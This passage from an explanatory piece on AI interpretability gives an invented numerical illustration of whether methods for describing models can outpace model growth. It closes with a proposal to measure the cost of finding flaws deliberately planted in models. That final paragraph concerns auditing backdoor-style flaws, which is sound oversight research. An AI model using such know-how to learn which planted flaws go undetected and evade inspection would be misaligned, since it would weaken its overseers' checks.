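A simple illustration shows why growth matters. Suppose that a complete description of today's leading model would take ten years, that methods become five times faster every year, and that each team keeps the methods it starts with. If the leading model also becomes *h* times harder to describe every year, a team that starts in year *t* on the newest model needs

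10 × (*h*/5)^*t* years

| Start | Years needed if models become 3 times harder a year | Years needed if models become 6 times harder a year |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10 | 10 |
| Year 2 | 3.6 | 14 |
| Year 4 | 1.3 | 21 |
| Year 6 | 0.5 | 30 |

In the first case, waiting makes sense for anyone who wants to describe a model while people are still using it. A team that starts now will finish long after companies have replaced the model, whereas a team that starts in year 6 will finish in less than six months. In the second case, no team catches up with the leading models, however long it waits. The human genome corresponds to *h* = 1 because its size is fixed.

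All the numbers here are invented, and the illustration assumes that nothing learned about one model helps with the next. Gao hopes to find recurring patterns that would make later models easier to characterize, and Ho says that different networks tend to develop similar circuits. If enough carries over, an early start on a small model is worth much more than the table indicates. That would support Gao's plan to begin with GPT-1, but not an attempt to characterize a leading model completely today.

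The missing figures would be easier to get for partial tools. Each year, researchers could measure the cost of finding a planted flaw in current models, at a fixed detection rate and a fixed rate of false alarms. People with rival methods could accept this measure because it doesn't depend on how anyone divides up a network. It would cover only the kinds of flaws that somebody thought to plant, so researchers couldn't use it to predict when they would have a complete characterization. But a falling cost would at least show that methods were improving faster than models were getting harder to inspect. Neither Amodei's 5 to 10 years nor Ho's 2028 came with a measured rate of this kind.
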